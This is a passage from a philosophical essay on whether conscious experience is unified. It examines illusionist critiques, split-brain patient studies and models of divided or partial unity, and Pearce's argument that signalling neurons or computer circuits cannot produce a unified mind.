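*Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to critics, raises a possibility that would threaten premise 1 more directly. If many separate events in the brain were each conscious, they ask, why would a person not have a jumbled stream of consciousness, or several selves? Her sense of a coherent consciousness might result from Orwellian tampering with her memory. This is close to Schwitzgebel's suggestion about the driver. But it concerns memory, whereas Mary judges that she is experiencing the song and the crowd together *now*, while both continue.

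### Disunity that nobody notices

Other critics argue that even judgements about present experience are less secure than they seem. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, asks the reader to imagine a street scene on a screen, in which a car changes from red to green just as the screen flickers. Most people fail to notice the change. If their inner experience of the colour changed at that moment, they were wrong about their own experience, since they thought nothing had changed. If it didn't change then, it changed only after they noticed the new colour, although we usually suppose that people notice colours because they experience them. Frankish thinks the puzzle arises because we wrongly picture experience as an inner display that we cannot be mistaken about.

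Like Dennett, he thinks people mistake the *availability* of detail for its presence. Blackmore (2002), in *There is no stream of consciousness*, makes a similar claim about the continuity of experience. For years she told her students to ask themselves "Am I conscious now?" as often as possible. They often reported that they always seemed conscious when they asked, but became less sure that they had been conscious a moment before. Blackmore concludes that there is no stream of experiences with definite contents. Her students' reports fit this, but they also fit the simpler idea that people forget most of what they experience without attending to it. The students were also not neutral observers, because they heard every week that the stream may be an illusion.

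Neither author discusses whether two experiences are together. A person could be wrong about how many colours she sees, or about what she saw a second ago, and still be right that she sees a red car while hearing a horn. To connect such mistakes with unity, the critic has to explain why separate experiences would seem to be together.

The novelist Scott Bakker has proposed the Blind Brain Theory to explain why experience seems unified. According to the theory, as summarised by the philosophy of mind website Conscious Entities (2012), very little of the information that the brain processes becomes conscious, and almost none of it is about the processing itself. People do not notice the limits of their information, just as they do not see a border around the visual field, so what they have seems complete. If the brain handles sight, sound and touch separately but sends no information about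 the separation, the person will not notice any gaps between them, and her experience will seem unified.

Bakker's point goes further than the blind spot, because the missing information is about how experiences are related rather than about a patch of the street. Conscious Entities doubts the comparison with the visual field. It argues that vision has to stop somewhere because it arranges things in positions, but distant sounds fade, and it hardly makes sense to ask where smell or consciousness as a whole has its edge. That is a fair objection to the picture of an edge, but Bakker's main point does not depend on that picture. A person can lack information about a division whether or not it resembles a border in space.

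Susan Hurley's examples show what such a division might be like. A woman might have two separate streams of consciousness, each containing the same sight and the same sound. In each stream she would find the sight and the sound together, and wrongly judge that her consciousness was unified. Bayne replies that the example depends on duplicate experiences. He counts experiences by their subject, their time and what they are like, so one woman cannot have two experiences of exactly the same kind at once. Even if she could, he sees no good evidence that ordinary people have duplicate experiences on a large scale.

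Bayne adds that the example no longer works if the streams differ. If one contained a sight and a sound, and the other contained the same sight and a smell, the woman would have a reason to deny that her experiences were unified. This is less clear than he suggests. To notice that the sound and the smell were not together, she would have to consider both at once. But each stream contains only one of them, and nothing seems to her to be missing from either. Bakker makes the same point about the visual field.

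So a person could have divided experiences and sincerely report that they were unified. That is a serious objection to treating introspection as proof of the unity thesis, but it does not show that anyone's experiences are divided. Even in Hurley's example, if it is possible, the woman has two streams of experience that are each unified, and one of them includes a sight and a sound together.

### How much do the critics deny?

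*Illusionism about unity* is the view that experience seems to be unified but is not, or is much less so than it seems. That description covers claims of very different strength, and it is easy to confuse them with a rejection of simplicity:

- no two experiences are ever phenomenally unified;
- some experiences are unified, but fewer of them, or less often or less fully than people believe;
- a person's experiences are unified, but the person who has them is made of parts.

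Premise 1 of the togetherness argument is false only if no two experiences are ever unified. Schwitzgebel makes the weaker suggestion that unified experiences may be the exception, and that unity may come in degrees. Someone who thinks that people are made of parts and have unified experiences is not an illusionist, but has to reject premise 2, that no composite could have experiences together.

Schwitzgebel's view supports premise 1 in one respect. When a reader asked whether the unity produced by introspection would be illusory, Schwitzgebel answered that introspection might *really* bring experiences together, and that the only mistake would be to infer that they had been together before. The refrigerator light does come on when the child opens the door. Similarly, if Mary's experiences come together when she attends to them, she has many experiences together at that moment.

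But the same view makes it harder to explain unity by the simplicity of the subject. Suppose the driver is a soul without parts, and his experiences are separate until he looks inward. He was as simple before he looked as he was afterwards, so his simplicity cannot explain why his experiences are now together. Something about looking inward explains it, and that might be a process in his brain. A defender of the togetherness argument can reply that simplicity is only *necessary* for unity, as premise 2 implies, and that introspection supplies the rest. This reply is consistent, but the defender must then give up the attractive idea that a soul's experiences are together simply because the soul has no parts to divide them among.

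### Does an illusion of unity have to be unified?

A natural objection to the claim that no two experiences are ever unified resembles Descartes's argument that he could not be deceived about his own existence.

1. It seems to Mary that she is experiencing the song and the crowd together.
2. This can seem so to her only if she has an experience in which both the song and the crowd appear.
3. In such an experience, they are already together.
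4. So if unity seems real to her, it is real.

Frankish faces a similar objection. He thinks that *qualia*, the private inner qualities that many people believe they are aware of when they see yellow or feel pain, are a kind of illusion. Critics reply that illusions are themselves made of qualia, so the illusion would contain what it was supposed to replace. Frankish answers that an illusion is a pattern of reactions. To be under the illusion of having qualia, people need only believe, feel and say what they would if they had them.

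Applied to unity, this answer implies that step 2 is false. For Mary's experiences to seem unified, she only has to react as she would if they were. She judges "this is all together", says so when asked, and is puzzled by philosophers who doubt it. None of these reactions has to include a unified experience. A computer that receives signals from a microphone and a camera can record "sound and movement at the same time", presumably without experiencing either. A judgement can be *about* togetherness, as the commander's judgement in Calcutta was about the order of events, without resting on an experience in which the things are together.

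The computer does have to use both signals to produce its record, unless it prints "together" whatever happens. Mary's judgement likewise requires at least access unity between the song and the crowd, so that part of the appearance is not an illusion. Frankish compares reports of experience with a fire alarm that plays a recording of the words "The fire alarm is going off!" The report cannot be wrong, because playing it is part of the alarm's going off. Mary's judgement may also be unable to be wrong about access unity, since making it brings the two contents together. But composites can have access unity, so this does not help the togetherness argument.

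Mary's judgement is presumably conscious, however, and the computer's record is not. If there is something it is like to think "the song and the crowd are together", her thought may itself be a unified experience. That would save a version of the objection, but the unified experience would be the thought, not the hearing and seeing. Thinking *about* a song and a crowd is different from hearing one and seeing the other; a person can think about coffee and sunrise together without tasting or seeing anything. The old argument that Kant called the Achilles was about a thought of this kind, so its defenders might be satisfied. But Sellars, who denied that a sensation of pink could be a state of neurons as physiologists describe them, accepted that a thought could be. The argument's defenders would still have to show that the unity of a conscious thought is more than the combined work of its parts.

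A better defence of step 2 is that togetherness does not seem to Mary like a conclusion. The colour-changing spot illustrates the difference between concluding that something happened and seeming to see it. If experimenters leave a slightly longer interval between the flashes, people report a still red spot, then a green one, and then a sense that the red spot "must have" moved. With the shorter interval, they may also judge that it moved, but they seem to see it happen. Mary's case is more like seeing the movement, because she does not work out that she must be hearing the song while seeing the crowd.

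Dennett and Kinsbourne reply that the two cases differ only in something the person notices, which is that in only one of them does she have a sense of realising afterwards that the spot moved. If they are right, an immediate impression of unity could also be a judgement, made without any sense of inference. Their opponents think this leaves out the experience itself, and Lockwood complained that judgements are too thin to make up what it is like to see.

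So a defender of premise 1 has to assume that how things seem to a person is at least sometimes a matter of experience, not only of her judgements and other reactions. Anyone who says that *all* unity is illusory has to assume the opposite. Mary cannot settle this by looking inward again, since both sides predict that she will find her experiences unified and say so.

A critic could accept that Mary really experiences the red of the traffic light and the sound of the song, and treat only their togetherness as a matter of judgement. This compromise is reasonable for sight and sound, or for driving and philosophy, but it is much harder to extend to every case. The red light has a left half and a right half, and if Mary really experiences a red disc, she experiences the two halves together. The critic could answer, as James might have, that the disc is a single experience without smaller ones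 inside it. But that experience would still present many things together, and a defender of the togetherness argument could ask how something made of parts could have it. To deny premise 1 in every case, a critic would have to go as far as Frankish and reject the inner red along with the unity.

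## Split-brain patients

Mary cannot tell by introspection whether connections in her brain unify her experiences. Surgeons have cut the largest of those connections in some people with epilepsy, so studying these patients may show whether dividing a brain also divides consciousness.

Philosophers and scientists were predicting how separating the brain's two hemispheres would affect the mind long before anyone performed the operation. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, describes a nineteenth-century argument against materialism: the brain is double, so if the mind were the brain it would be double too, but the mind is single. Arthur Wigan, a materialist, accepted in 1844 that everybody has two minds. Most materialists replied that the mind is single because a thick band of fibres, the *corpus callosum*, joins the hemispheres. Gustav Fechner, a founder of experimental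 psychology, inferred in 1860 that cutting this band would turn one self into two, as cutting a worm in half was supposed to make two worms. William McDougall, a psychologist who believed in the soul, expected his consciousness to stay single if his corpus callosum were cut. He asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut it if he ever became incurably ill, but the operation never took place.

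### The operation and the classic test

The corpus callosum mostly connects matching areas of the two hemispheres. It carries information between them, including from sight and touch, but epileptic seizures can also spread across it. Surgeons cut it to stop this spread when other treatments have failed. A *callosotomy* cuts only the corpus callosum, while a *commissurotomy* also cuts smaller connections nearby. Both operations leave the hemispheres connected through deeper parts of the brain.

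The first patients, operated on around 1940, seemed almost unchanged, and one neurophysiologist joked that the corpus callosum did nothing except spread seizures. The surgeon had probably not cut all of it, and the doctors who examined the patients did not test each hemisphere separately. Bill Jenkins, who had the operation in 1962, showed why separate testing matters. When a psychologist asked him to copy a pattern with coloured blocks, he could not do it using both hands. Joseph Bogen, a colleague of his surgeon, then asked him to use only his left hand, and he copied the patterns quite quickly.

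Each hemisphere mostly controls the opposite hand and receives fine touch from it. Each also sees only what lies on the opposite side of where the person is looking, whichever eye the light enters. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. If an experimenter briefly shows the word TAXABLE while the person is looking at the point between TAX and ABLE, TAX goes to the right hemisphere and ABLE to the left. Normally the corpus callosum lets the hemispheres share the two parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a split-brain patient will say the word was ABLE but will typically write TAX with the left hand.

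Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga developed tests of this kind in the 1960s. In one Sperry described in 1968, a dollar sign appeared on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen only the question mark. He then closed his eyes and drew a dollar sign with his left hand. When the experimenter asked what he had drawn, he said it was a question mark, and he corrected himself only once he could look at the paper. Touch gives similar results. According to UC Santa Barbara, the neuroscientist Michael Miller describes patients who hold a comb in their left hand and, when told to use the object, run it through their hair. Yet patients usually cannot name an object they feel only with that hand.

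Outside the laboratory, the same people drive, hold jobs and say they feel no different. Some complain about the left hand, which may unbutton a shirt they are trying to button. But most of the time, nobody who met them would suspect they had two minds.

### One perceiver who cannot compare what is on the left and right?

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the textbook account in *Split brain*. They tested two patients after scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Both could tell whether something had appeared anywhere in their visual field, and they did far better than chance at reporting where it was, which way it was turned and what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in speech, even on trials where they felt very confident. But they could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. Pinto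 and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

If only the left hemisphere can speak, and it receives nothing from the left side of the scene, a patient should not be able to say what appeared there. Spoken answers are therefore the most important part of the evidence. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, a letter whose authors include Gazzaniga, offer three explanations that do not require a single perceiver:

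- The hemispheres may exchange simple information, such as where something is, through deeper parts of the brain.
- Either hemisphere may be able to point with either hand.
- One hemisphere may *cross-cue* the other, for example by making a tiny movement of the eyes or face that the other can detect.

They support cross-cueing with a 1971 experiment by Gazzaniga and Steven Hillyard, in which two patients named which of two numbers had appeared on the left. Both succeeded but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than for numbers on the right. One of them, LB, could also name any number from 2 to 9, taking longer for larger ones. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". Pinto's group did not report response times for spoken answers, so it could not rule out something similar. For pointing, response times were about the same in both conditions, but that could be because the hemisphere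 that saw the target also moved the hand.

Another patient, JW, shows how easily an experimenter can mistake two separate contributions for one thought. When one hemisphere saw "bow" and the other saw "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But after "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and he never drew a hot dog. Each hemisphere had apparently used the same hand to draw its own word, without combining the two words.

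Volz and colleagues also argue that split-brain patients have a separate stream of consciousness in the right hemisphere. Patients find a target about twice as fast when a display is divided between the two sides of the visual field, but dividing it doesn't help other people. Patients can also remember two visual sequences at once, one on each side, which people with an intact brain could not do. These results show that the hemispheres work independently, but they are weaker evidence that each has its own consciousness, since many unconscious processes also run independently in an ordinary brain.

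In *Split-Brain* (de Haan et al., 2020), Pinto and Volz joined Bayne, Schechter, Corballis and others in reviewing the evidence. They agree that the operation causes a broad but incomplete breakdown in how the hemispheres work together. Patients can usually tell whether two lines, one on each side, would meet if extended, and they can see a dot jump from one side to the other. The review concludes that there is not enough evidence to say whether a patient has one consciousness or two. It suggests asking patients to choose freely among four options and to show their choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. Two independent agents choosing at random would agree only about a quarter of the time.

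Even a clear result from that experiment would not settle whether patients' experiences are phenomenally unified. The reviewers define unified consciousness as having only one first-person perspective, which is a claim about how many subjects there are. A single subject might still experience TAX and experience ABLE without experiencing them together. Pinto's group, which still defends a single mind, reports in *Visual integration across fixation* that a patient could still deliberately combine what was on the left and right, but no longer did so automatically and was unaware of this failure. So people can lose a connection between two parts of what they see without noticing, much as critics of introspection suspected.

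### One centimetre of corpus callosum

Surgeons now rarely perform the operation on adults, but a group in Germany and the United States has found new patients. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared BT, a man whose surgeons had left about a centimetre at the back of his corpus callosum uncut, with three people whose corpus callosum was completely cut. BT passed all the tests. The researchers had expected him to pass only the visual ones, because anatomists have long thought that the remaining part, the *splenium*, mainly carries visual information.

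In the table, the first score in each pair is for trials that needed only one hemisphere, and the second is for trials that needed both.

| Task | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (fully cut) | TJ (fully cut) | LJ (fully cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are shown on the right; on the left | 4/4; 4/4 | 4/5; 2/5 | 3/3; 0/3 | not available |
| Show where a finger was touched, using the same hand; the other hand | 10/10; 10/10 | 7/8; 3/8 | 26/26; 4/30 | 3/4; 0/3 |
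| Name an object held in the right hand; in the left hand | 5/5; 4/5 | 5/5; 3/5 | 6/6; 0/1 | 4/5; 1/5 |

TJ had only one trial with an object in her left hand because she insisted that she felt nothing there. Yet she showed without error where that hand had been touched, as long as she answered with the same hand. When she failed to arrange coloured blocks into patterns with her right hand, she said something was wrong with her vision. She then made most of the patterns easily with her left hand.

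In the three fully split patients, Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control that Pinto's group had reported, and they suggest that cross-cueing explains the earlier results. But these patients were tested six months to three years after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had had many years to adapt. Adaptation might also explain BT's scores, since he had had six years to recover, and some earlier patients with only a splenium failed certain tests within months of surgery. There were also few trials. Still, all four patients kept their deeper connections, and only BT kept any of the corpus callosum, so the centimetre he kept probably explains much of the difference between his results and theirs.

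Brain scans support this. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) reports that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients who kept part of the corpus callosum. A complete cut disrupted this coordination, but in a later abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the group says that some networks for sensation and movement still seemed coordinated in fully split patients. The group therefore scanned eight patients at rest and during a film to test whether the hemispheres might appear connected simply because they receive the same input at the same time.

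### Does losing access unity mean losing phenomenal unity?

All these tests measure *access* unity, which is whether a patient can use two contents together, but the togetherness argument is about *phenomenal* unity. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, Bayne (2008) examines how one might draw conclusions about phenomenal unity from evidence about access unity. His example is the word "key-ring", but the argument works equally well for TAXABLE.

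1. The patient has an experience of TAX and, at the same time, an experience of ABLE.
2. The patient has no experience of TAX and ABLE together.
3. If the two experiences were phenomenally unified, the patient would have an experience of both together.
4. So the two experiences are not phenomenally unified.

Step 3 is very plausible, because phenomenal unity more or less is having an experience of both together. For the same reason, step 2 comes close to assuming the conclusion, so it needs support from the patient's behaviour. Nothing the patient says or does with either hand shows any sign of an experience of both. But perhaps the patient has such an experience and cannot use all of it.

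Bayne once gave that answer. In their 2003 paper, he and Chalmers compared split-brain patients with the viewers in Sperling's experiment, who seemed to see a whole grid of letters but could report only some of them. By 2008 he had found two problems with the comparison. Split-brain patients do not say they saw more than they can name, as Sperling's viewers did. A limit on how much a person can report also does not explain why the patient can say only ABLE but can write only TAX with the left hand, since TAX is no harder to say than ABLE.

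In *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, Bayne proposes that if two experiences are phenomenally unified, then, other things being equal, the same mental systems can use both. Other things are not always equal, as in an experiment where the psychologist Anthony Marcel asked healthy people to report a flash of light by blinking, pressing a button and saying "yes" at the same time. On a single trial, a person might press the button but not say "yes", and often did not notice the inconsistency. Few would conclude that these people had a separate stream of consciousness for each kind of answer. Bayne also suspects that consciousness is less centralised than many theories suppose, so that pain, for example, may be better connected with some kinds of behaviour than with others.

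The way an experimenter asks a question may also change what a person experiences. One patient with brain damage was asked to mark the middle of a series of lines. With his right hand he marked them too far to the right, as if he were unaware of their left ends, but he did not make this mistake with his left hand. Using his left hand may have made his right hemisphere more active and so made him conscious of the whole line. If something similar happens in split-brain patients, asking for a drawing with the left hand might make them conscious of TAX, and asking for speech might make them conscious of ABLE. They might never be conscious of both at once, in which case step 1 would be false.

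Defenders of *recurrent processing theory*, which separates consciousness from attention and report, question the principle more broadly. De Haan and colleagues explain that when healthy people follow several moving objects, each hemisphere tracks only those on the opposite side, yet people seem to experience all the objects together. On this theory, a split-brain patient might also experience them together but have more trouble reporting it. However, the comparison relies on how things seem to people, who might not notice if their experiences of the two sides were separate.

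Losing access unity is therefore good evidence of losing phenomenal unity, but not proof. The evidence is strongest when the two contents are equally simple and of the same kind, as TAX and ABLE are. Anyone who dismisses this evidence entirely will have trouble saying what could show that another person's experiences were separate.

### Two streams or one that switches sides?

On the *two-streams* model, each hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness, so one contains TAX and the other contains ABLE. This explains the classic tests simply if both hemispheres are conscious, and there is good evidence that they are. Sperry found that the right hemisphere of split-brain patients recognised pictures, and responded to them emotionally, about as well as the left. Patients can also remain conscious after doctors anaesthetise or remove one hemisphere. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (Wafa, 2026)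 mentions both procedures and proposes that even an ordinary mind consists of two overlapping systems whose unity is only apparent. Some unity would remain even then, because many experiences could still occur together within each system.

The model has more difficulty explaining daily life, where patients show less conflict than we would expect if two streams guided one body. A defender can reply that outside the laboratory patients move their eyes freely, so both hemispheres soon see the same things and usually want to do the same things. But then a patient would often have two experiences of the same kind at once, which Bayne's way of counting experiences does not allow for a single subject. Schechter avoids this objection because she believes a split-brain patient contains two subjects, though only one person.

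Bayne prefers the *switch* model, on which the patient has a single, unified stream of consciousness that moves from one hemisphere to the other. Some patients seem to lose awareness of what one hemisphere is doing when the other takes control. If consciousness requires focused attention, and the hemispheres compete for attention, only one of them would be conscious at a time. Bayne also argues from the unity thesis itself. If a patient is one subject, and all of a subject's experiences must be unified, the patient cannot have two streams. Because this argument relies on the unity thesis, it can't be used to test whether split-brain patients refute that thesis.

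According to the encyclopedia, Christopher Hill objects that the brain does not seem to distribute attention as this model requires. Attending to one spot on the left makes people attend less to other places on the left, but has little effect on their attention to the right. The patients who remembered two sequences at once are also a problem for Bayne, who would have to say that one hemisphere remembered its sequence unconsciously. Bayne admits that the greatest challenge to his model is that patients rarely notice any conflict between their hemispheres, though a stream of consciousness that moved between them should sometimes reveal one. He suggests that these patients may be like other people with brain damage who are unaware of their own impairments.

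Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley, think that patients have two streams of consciousness during demanding tests and only one the rest of the time. The corpus callosum is severed in both situations, so something else must join the streams outside the tests. Hurley suggests that the hemispheres affect each other through the body and the world, as when one turns the head and so changes what both see. Critics such as Schechter reply that this kind of influence does not combine two minds into one, since two people carrying a table also affect what each other feels.

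### How partial unity would work

Suppose that the patient is frightened while looking at the screen. Call the experience of TAX *A*, the experience of ABLE *B*, and the fear *C*. On the *partial unity* model:

- *A* is phenomenally unified with *C*, so there is something it is like to see TAX while afraid.
- *B* is phenomenally unified with *C*, so there is something it is like to see ABLE while afraid.
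- *A* is not phenomenally unified with *B*, so there is nothing it is like to see TAX and ABLE together.

These claims are consistent only if phenomenal unity is not *transitive*. "Is the same height as" is transitive, because if Ann is the same height as Carl and Carl is the same height as Ben, Ann is the same height as Ben. "Lives next door to" is not, because Carl can live between Ann and Ben. If phenomenal unity is also not transitive, the fear can be unified with each word without the words being unified with each other. There would then be two wholes that share the fear, *A* with *C* and *B* with *C*, but no total experience containing all three.

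The model fits the evidence well. Surgeons leave the deeper parts of the brain connected, and many researchers think emotion depends on those parts, so one fear could be linked to both hemispheres. Unity could also vary with the situation, which might explain why patients seem more divided in the laboratory than at home.

Many philosophers reject partial unity because they cannot imagine what it would be like. Schechter does not think this is a good reason. Nobody can imagine, from a single point of view, what having two separate streams of consciousness would be like either, and it would be unreasonable to rule out both models before looking at any patients.

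A more serious problem is that a patient with two separate fears would behave just like a patient with one shared fear. One fear would accompany TAX in the right hemisphere, and an identical one would accompany ABLE in the left. To tell these cases apart, we would have to know how many experiences one brain process can produce. Schechter also questions whether emotion depends only on the deeper, undivided parts of the brain.

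She has a further argument against sharing. If there are independent reasons to think that *A* and *B* belong to different subjects, a single fear unified with both would belong to two subjects at once. She thinks this is impossible because an experience's identity depends partly on whose it is. The encyclopedia answers that two subjects might share some brain tissue, and that this tissue might be enough to produce an experience belonging to both. Luke Roelofs defends a similar kind of sharing between a person and their parts. So partial unity remains possible, but the patients' behaviour does not show that it occurs.

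These patients also do not clearly refute the unity thesis. A counterexample would have to be *one* subject whose experiences are not unified, but on Schechter's view each patient is two subjects, and on Bayne's the experiences are unified. Bayne also treats the thesis as only a biological necessity, so a case produced by surgical damage would not refute it.

### What can a believer in a simple soul say?

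Suppose the operation does end phenomenal unity, so that a patient who would once have experienced TAX and ABLE together no longer does. The surgeons changed only the connections between parts of the brain, so the patient must have needed those connections to have the experiences together. This does not refute premise 2 of the togetherness argument, that no composite could have experiences together. A soul without parts might need an intact brain to have certain experiences together, as a violinist needs at least two strings to play two notes at once but is not part of the violin.

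However, as with the absorbed driver, the soul's simplicity cannot fully explain unity. If the patient has one soul, the operation left it as simple as before, yet the patient's experiences were no longer unified.

McDougall would have said that the soul still has all the experiences together, and that the operation only prevents the patient from reporting or using them together. Nobody can rule this out, because tests can only show what the patient can report or use. But it implies that the soul experiences TAX and ABLE together while the patient sincerely denies having seen TAX. Anyone who accepts this view also loses the best evidence for unity in ordinary people, because that evidence depends on trusting what they say about their experiences.

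The switch model fits better with the idea of a soul, because the soul would always have a unified consciousness and would receive information from one hemisphere at a time. Someone who believes in souls might go further and say that the soul is permanently connected only to the left hemisphere, and that the right is an unconscious machine. That is hard to reconcile with how well the right hemisphere recognises things and responds to them. Even on the switch model, the state of the corpus callosum determines which experiences the soul can have together.

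Another option is that the patient has two souls after the operation. Hasker thinks that a working brain produces its soul, so two separated hemispheres might produce two. This avoids the strange idea that God supplies a second soul after each operation, but it is hard to say when the second soul would appear. BT, who has a centimetre of corpus callosum left, behaves like one person, while other patients who have none show signs of division. If surgeons cut that last centimetre one fibre at a time, the puzzle about joining two brains fibre by fibre arises in reverse. A materialist can again deny that any single fibre is decisive, but a second soul would have to appear all at once, because a thing without parts presumably cannot half exist.

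A sudden change is not absurd in itself, and some materialists might accept one too. According to integrated information theory, a system has one consciousness as long as the whole is more integrated than its parts, and several once that stops being true. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, the neuroscientist Christof Koch cites partial and complete split-brain patients as evidence for a prediction of the theory. The patients' behaviour fits a threshold of this kind, but comparing one man who has a centimetre of corpus callosum left with a few people who have none cannot show how sharp the threshold is.

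Even on the two-streams model, the believer can fairly ask the materialist how the billions of cells in the right hemisphere bring the T, the A and the X into one experience of TAX. Cutting the corpus callosum separates TAX from ABLE, but this does not explain how the three letters are experienced together.

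## Neurons and computer circuits as discrete parts

The cells within a single hemisphere are also separate, and they affect one another mostly by sending signals, as the logic gates in a computer do. The philosopher David Pearce pictures neurons as "pixels" of experience and argues that no amount of signalling could join them together. He concludes that ordinary computers have no unified minds and that the brain must do something besides signalling.

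### Pearce's argument

Vinding (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, asked Pearce why he doubts that digital computers could be conscious. Pearce supposes, for the sake of argument, that every 1 and 0 in a computer is a speck of experience. When the computer ran a program, the specks would change in the same pattern as the bits, but nothing in the program would merge them. Pearce calls the result a "micro-experiential zombie", which has many tiny experiences but no mind. A faster or more complicated program would only change the pattern of specks. He says the same about artificial neural networks, and about a brain whose 86 billion neurons did nothing but signal to one another.

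His reasoning is roughly this:

1. People experience many things together.
2. An experience is a physical state, as that state is in itself.
3. Whatever is true of a large system follows from the physics of its parts and their interactions.
4. Parts that only exchange signals remain separate things, however they are connected.
5. If each part had a pixel of experience, signals would change the pixels without combining them.
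6. So a system whose parts only exchange signals has no unified experience.
7. So the brain does something other than exchange signals.

Step 1 requires very little unity. Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute argued in *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind* (2015) that any unity needs explaining, even that of recognising a hand as a hand. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson, in *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (2025), require only that a person has ever seen two words at once. Someone who shares Schwitzgebel's doubt that an absorbed driver's experiences are all unified must therefore still answer Pearce's argument.

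Step 2 combines physicalism, the view that everything is physical, with an idea Lockwood took from Russell, that experience shows us what some matter is like from within. Pearce also suggests that the basic fields of physics consist of experience, which is where the pixels come from. Most materialists think a single neuron experiences nothing. Pearce replies that a computer made of lifeless bits is then a zombie too. This relies on his further assumption that experience cannot come from things that have none. If a materialist could explain how cells that experience nothing produce any experience, that might also explain why the experience is unified.

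Step 3 rules out *strong emergence*, in which a whole has a property that nobody could work out from its parts, even with perfect knowledge of them. *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) gives the example of a traffic jam that stops each car from going faster than ten miles an hour but results entirely from what the cars do to one another. The jam is only *weakly* emergent. If unified experience were strongly emergent, there might simply be a law of nature that cells connected in a certain way share one experience.

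Pearce says that reality would be lawless if strong emergence occurred. That seems exaggerated, since strong emergence could follow a law that holds without exception. The stronger objection is that physics would be incomplete. If unified experiences affected what people do, neurons would sometimes behave in ways that physics could not predict, and nobody has observed this. This gives Pearce a good reason to avoid strong emergence, but it doesn't prove that strong emergence never occurs.

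Vinding illustrates steps 4 and 5 with lighthouses that exchange signals across hundreds of kilometres. It is hard to believe that the lighthouses share a mind, and Pearce thinks that separate neurons are no more able to share one. But cars can form a traffic jam while remaining separate. Pearce could answer that a jam is only a convenient description of many cars, whereas Mary's experience exists for her whether or not anyone describes it. That difference is real, but it does not show that her experience is more than weakly emergent, and step 5 assumes that signalling alone could not produce her experience.

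Pearce accepts the togetherness argument's claim that a thing made of separate parts could not have many experiences together, but he avoids positing a soul by denying that the brain is fundamentally made of separate parts. In Vinding's summary, the next step is that if a mind is both unified and physical, we should look for a physical state that is itself unified. This step resembles premise 3 of the seamlessness argument, because it requires the brain state to share a feature of the experience. A philosopher who follows Tye in treating togetherness as part of what an experience presents need not look for such a state.

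### Synchronous firing

One proposal is that the brain uses timing to bind features into objects. When a person looks at a red square and a green circle, the neurons for red and for square may fire in step, perhaps about 40 times a second. The neurons for green and for circle would also fire in step, but at different moments.

Bayne (2010), in *The Quilt of Consciousness*, finds some evidence for this account of feature binding, though researchers dispute it. He finds no independent evidence that synchrony explains consciousness. Binding also seems to happen unconsciously. Some patients with brain damage ignore everything on their left. A word flashed on that side can still speed up their response to a related word on the right, although they seem unaware of the first word. Their brains must have put the parts of the unnoticed word together.

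Timing also fails to explain phenomenal unity because the person sees the square together with the circle, yet on this hypothesis the neurons for the two objects fire at different moments. Explaining the unity would require some wider synchrony that covers everything the person experiences. But Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, point out that neural activity is intense and synchronous during generalised epileptic seizures, when people lose consciousness.

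Pearce objects that firing at the same time does not turn many cells into one thing. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy add that, according to relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. This disagreement matters only if unity requires exact simultaneity. Mary and somebody walking past her car would disagree about the timing of events 10 centimetres apart in her brain by roughly a billionth of a billionth of a second, far too little to affect whether neurons fire in step.

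### Quantum coherence

Pearce conjectures that a person's unified experience is a quantum *superposition* involving many neurons. A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1, but a quantum system can be in a superposition of both. This is a single state with its own effects, not a 0 or 1 that nobody has observed yet. When a superposition involves many particles, describing each particle separately may leave out part of the state of the whole.

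The usual objection is *decoherence*. Contact with the surroundings quickly disrupts the relations that hold a superposition together, after which the parts behave like ordinary separate objects. Pearce accepts that a superposition of neurons in the warm brain would last a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) at most. Thoughts and perceptions take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, so the superposition seems far too brief to be a thought.

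Pearce replies that a superposition need not last as long as a thought. When somebody sees a cat, the neurons for its edges, colour and movement fire at about the same time, and he suggests that each fleeting superposition of those neurons might be an experience of a cat. To explain why such brief states would have orderly contents and not be noise, he appeals to the physicist Wojciech Zurek's "quantum Darwinism", in which some states survive contact with their surroundings and others do not. But superpositions of different firing patterns are exactly the kind that do not survive, so the theory seems to count against his proposal. Pearce admits that he has not derived the ordinary brain from such states.

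The proposal has other difficulties. A neuron does almost nothing in one femtosecond, and Mary's report that she hears the song while seeing the crowd depends on much slower signals. On Pearce's view, those signals do not unify her experiences, so it is unclear why her report should be evidence of their unity. He also says a dreamlessly sleeping brain is just a pack of neurons, but superpositions presumably decay about as fast in a sleeping brain as in a waking one. And he thinks the whole universe may be one gigantic superposition without being a mind. If so, being a single physical state is not enough for unified experience.

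Pearce proposes a test that would use interference between molecules to look for the superpositions. Pearce (2016) concedes that most physicists would dismiss the effect as short-lived and irrelevant to the mind. Finding it would not show that it matters to the mind, because standard quantum theory already allows such brief superpositions, and the disputed claim is that they are experiences. Failing to find the predicted interference would count more clearly against his view. His argument about computers does not apply to future quantum computers, but he sees no reason to expect that they would feel pleasure or pain.

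### Electromagnetic fields

The electrical activity of neurons produces an electromagnetic field that extends through the brain and beyond the skull. Some theorists identify consciousness with this field. They argue that a field, unlike a collection of cells, is one physical thing, and that it combines information from all the neurons that produce it.

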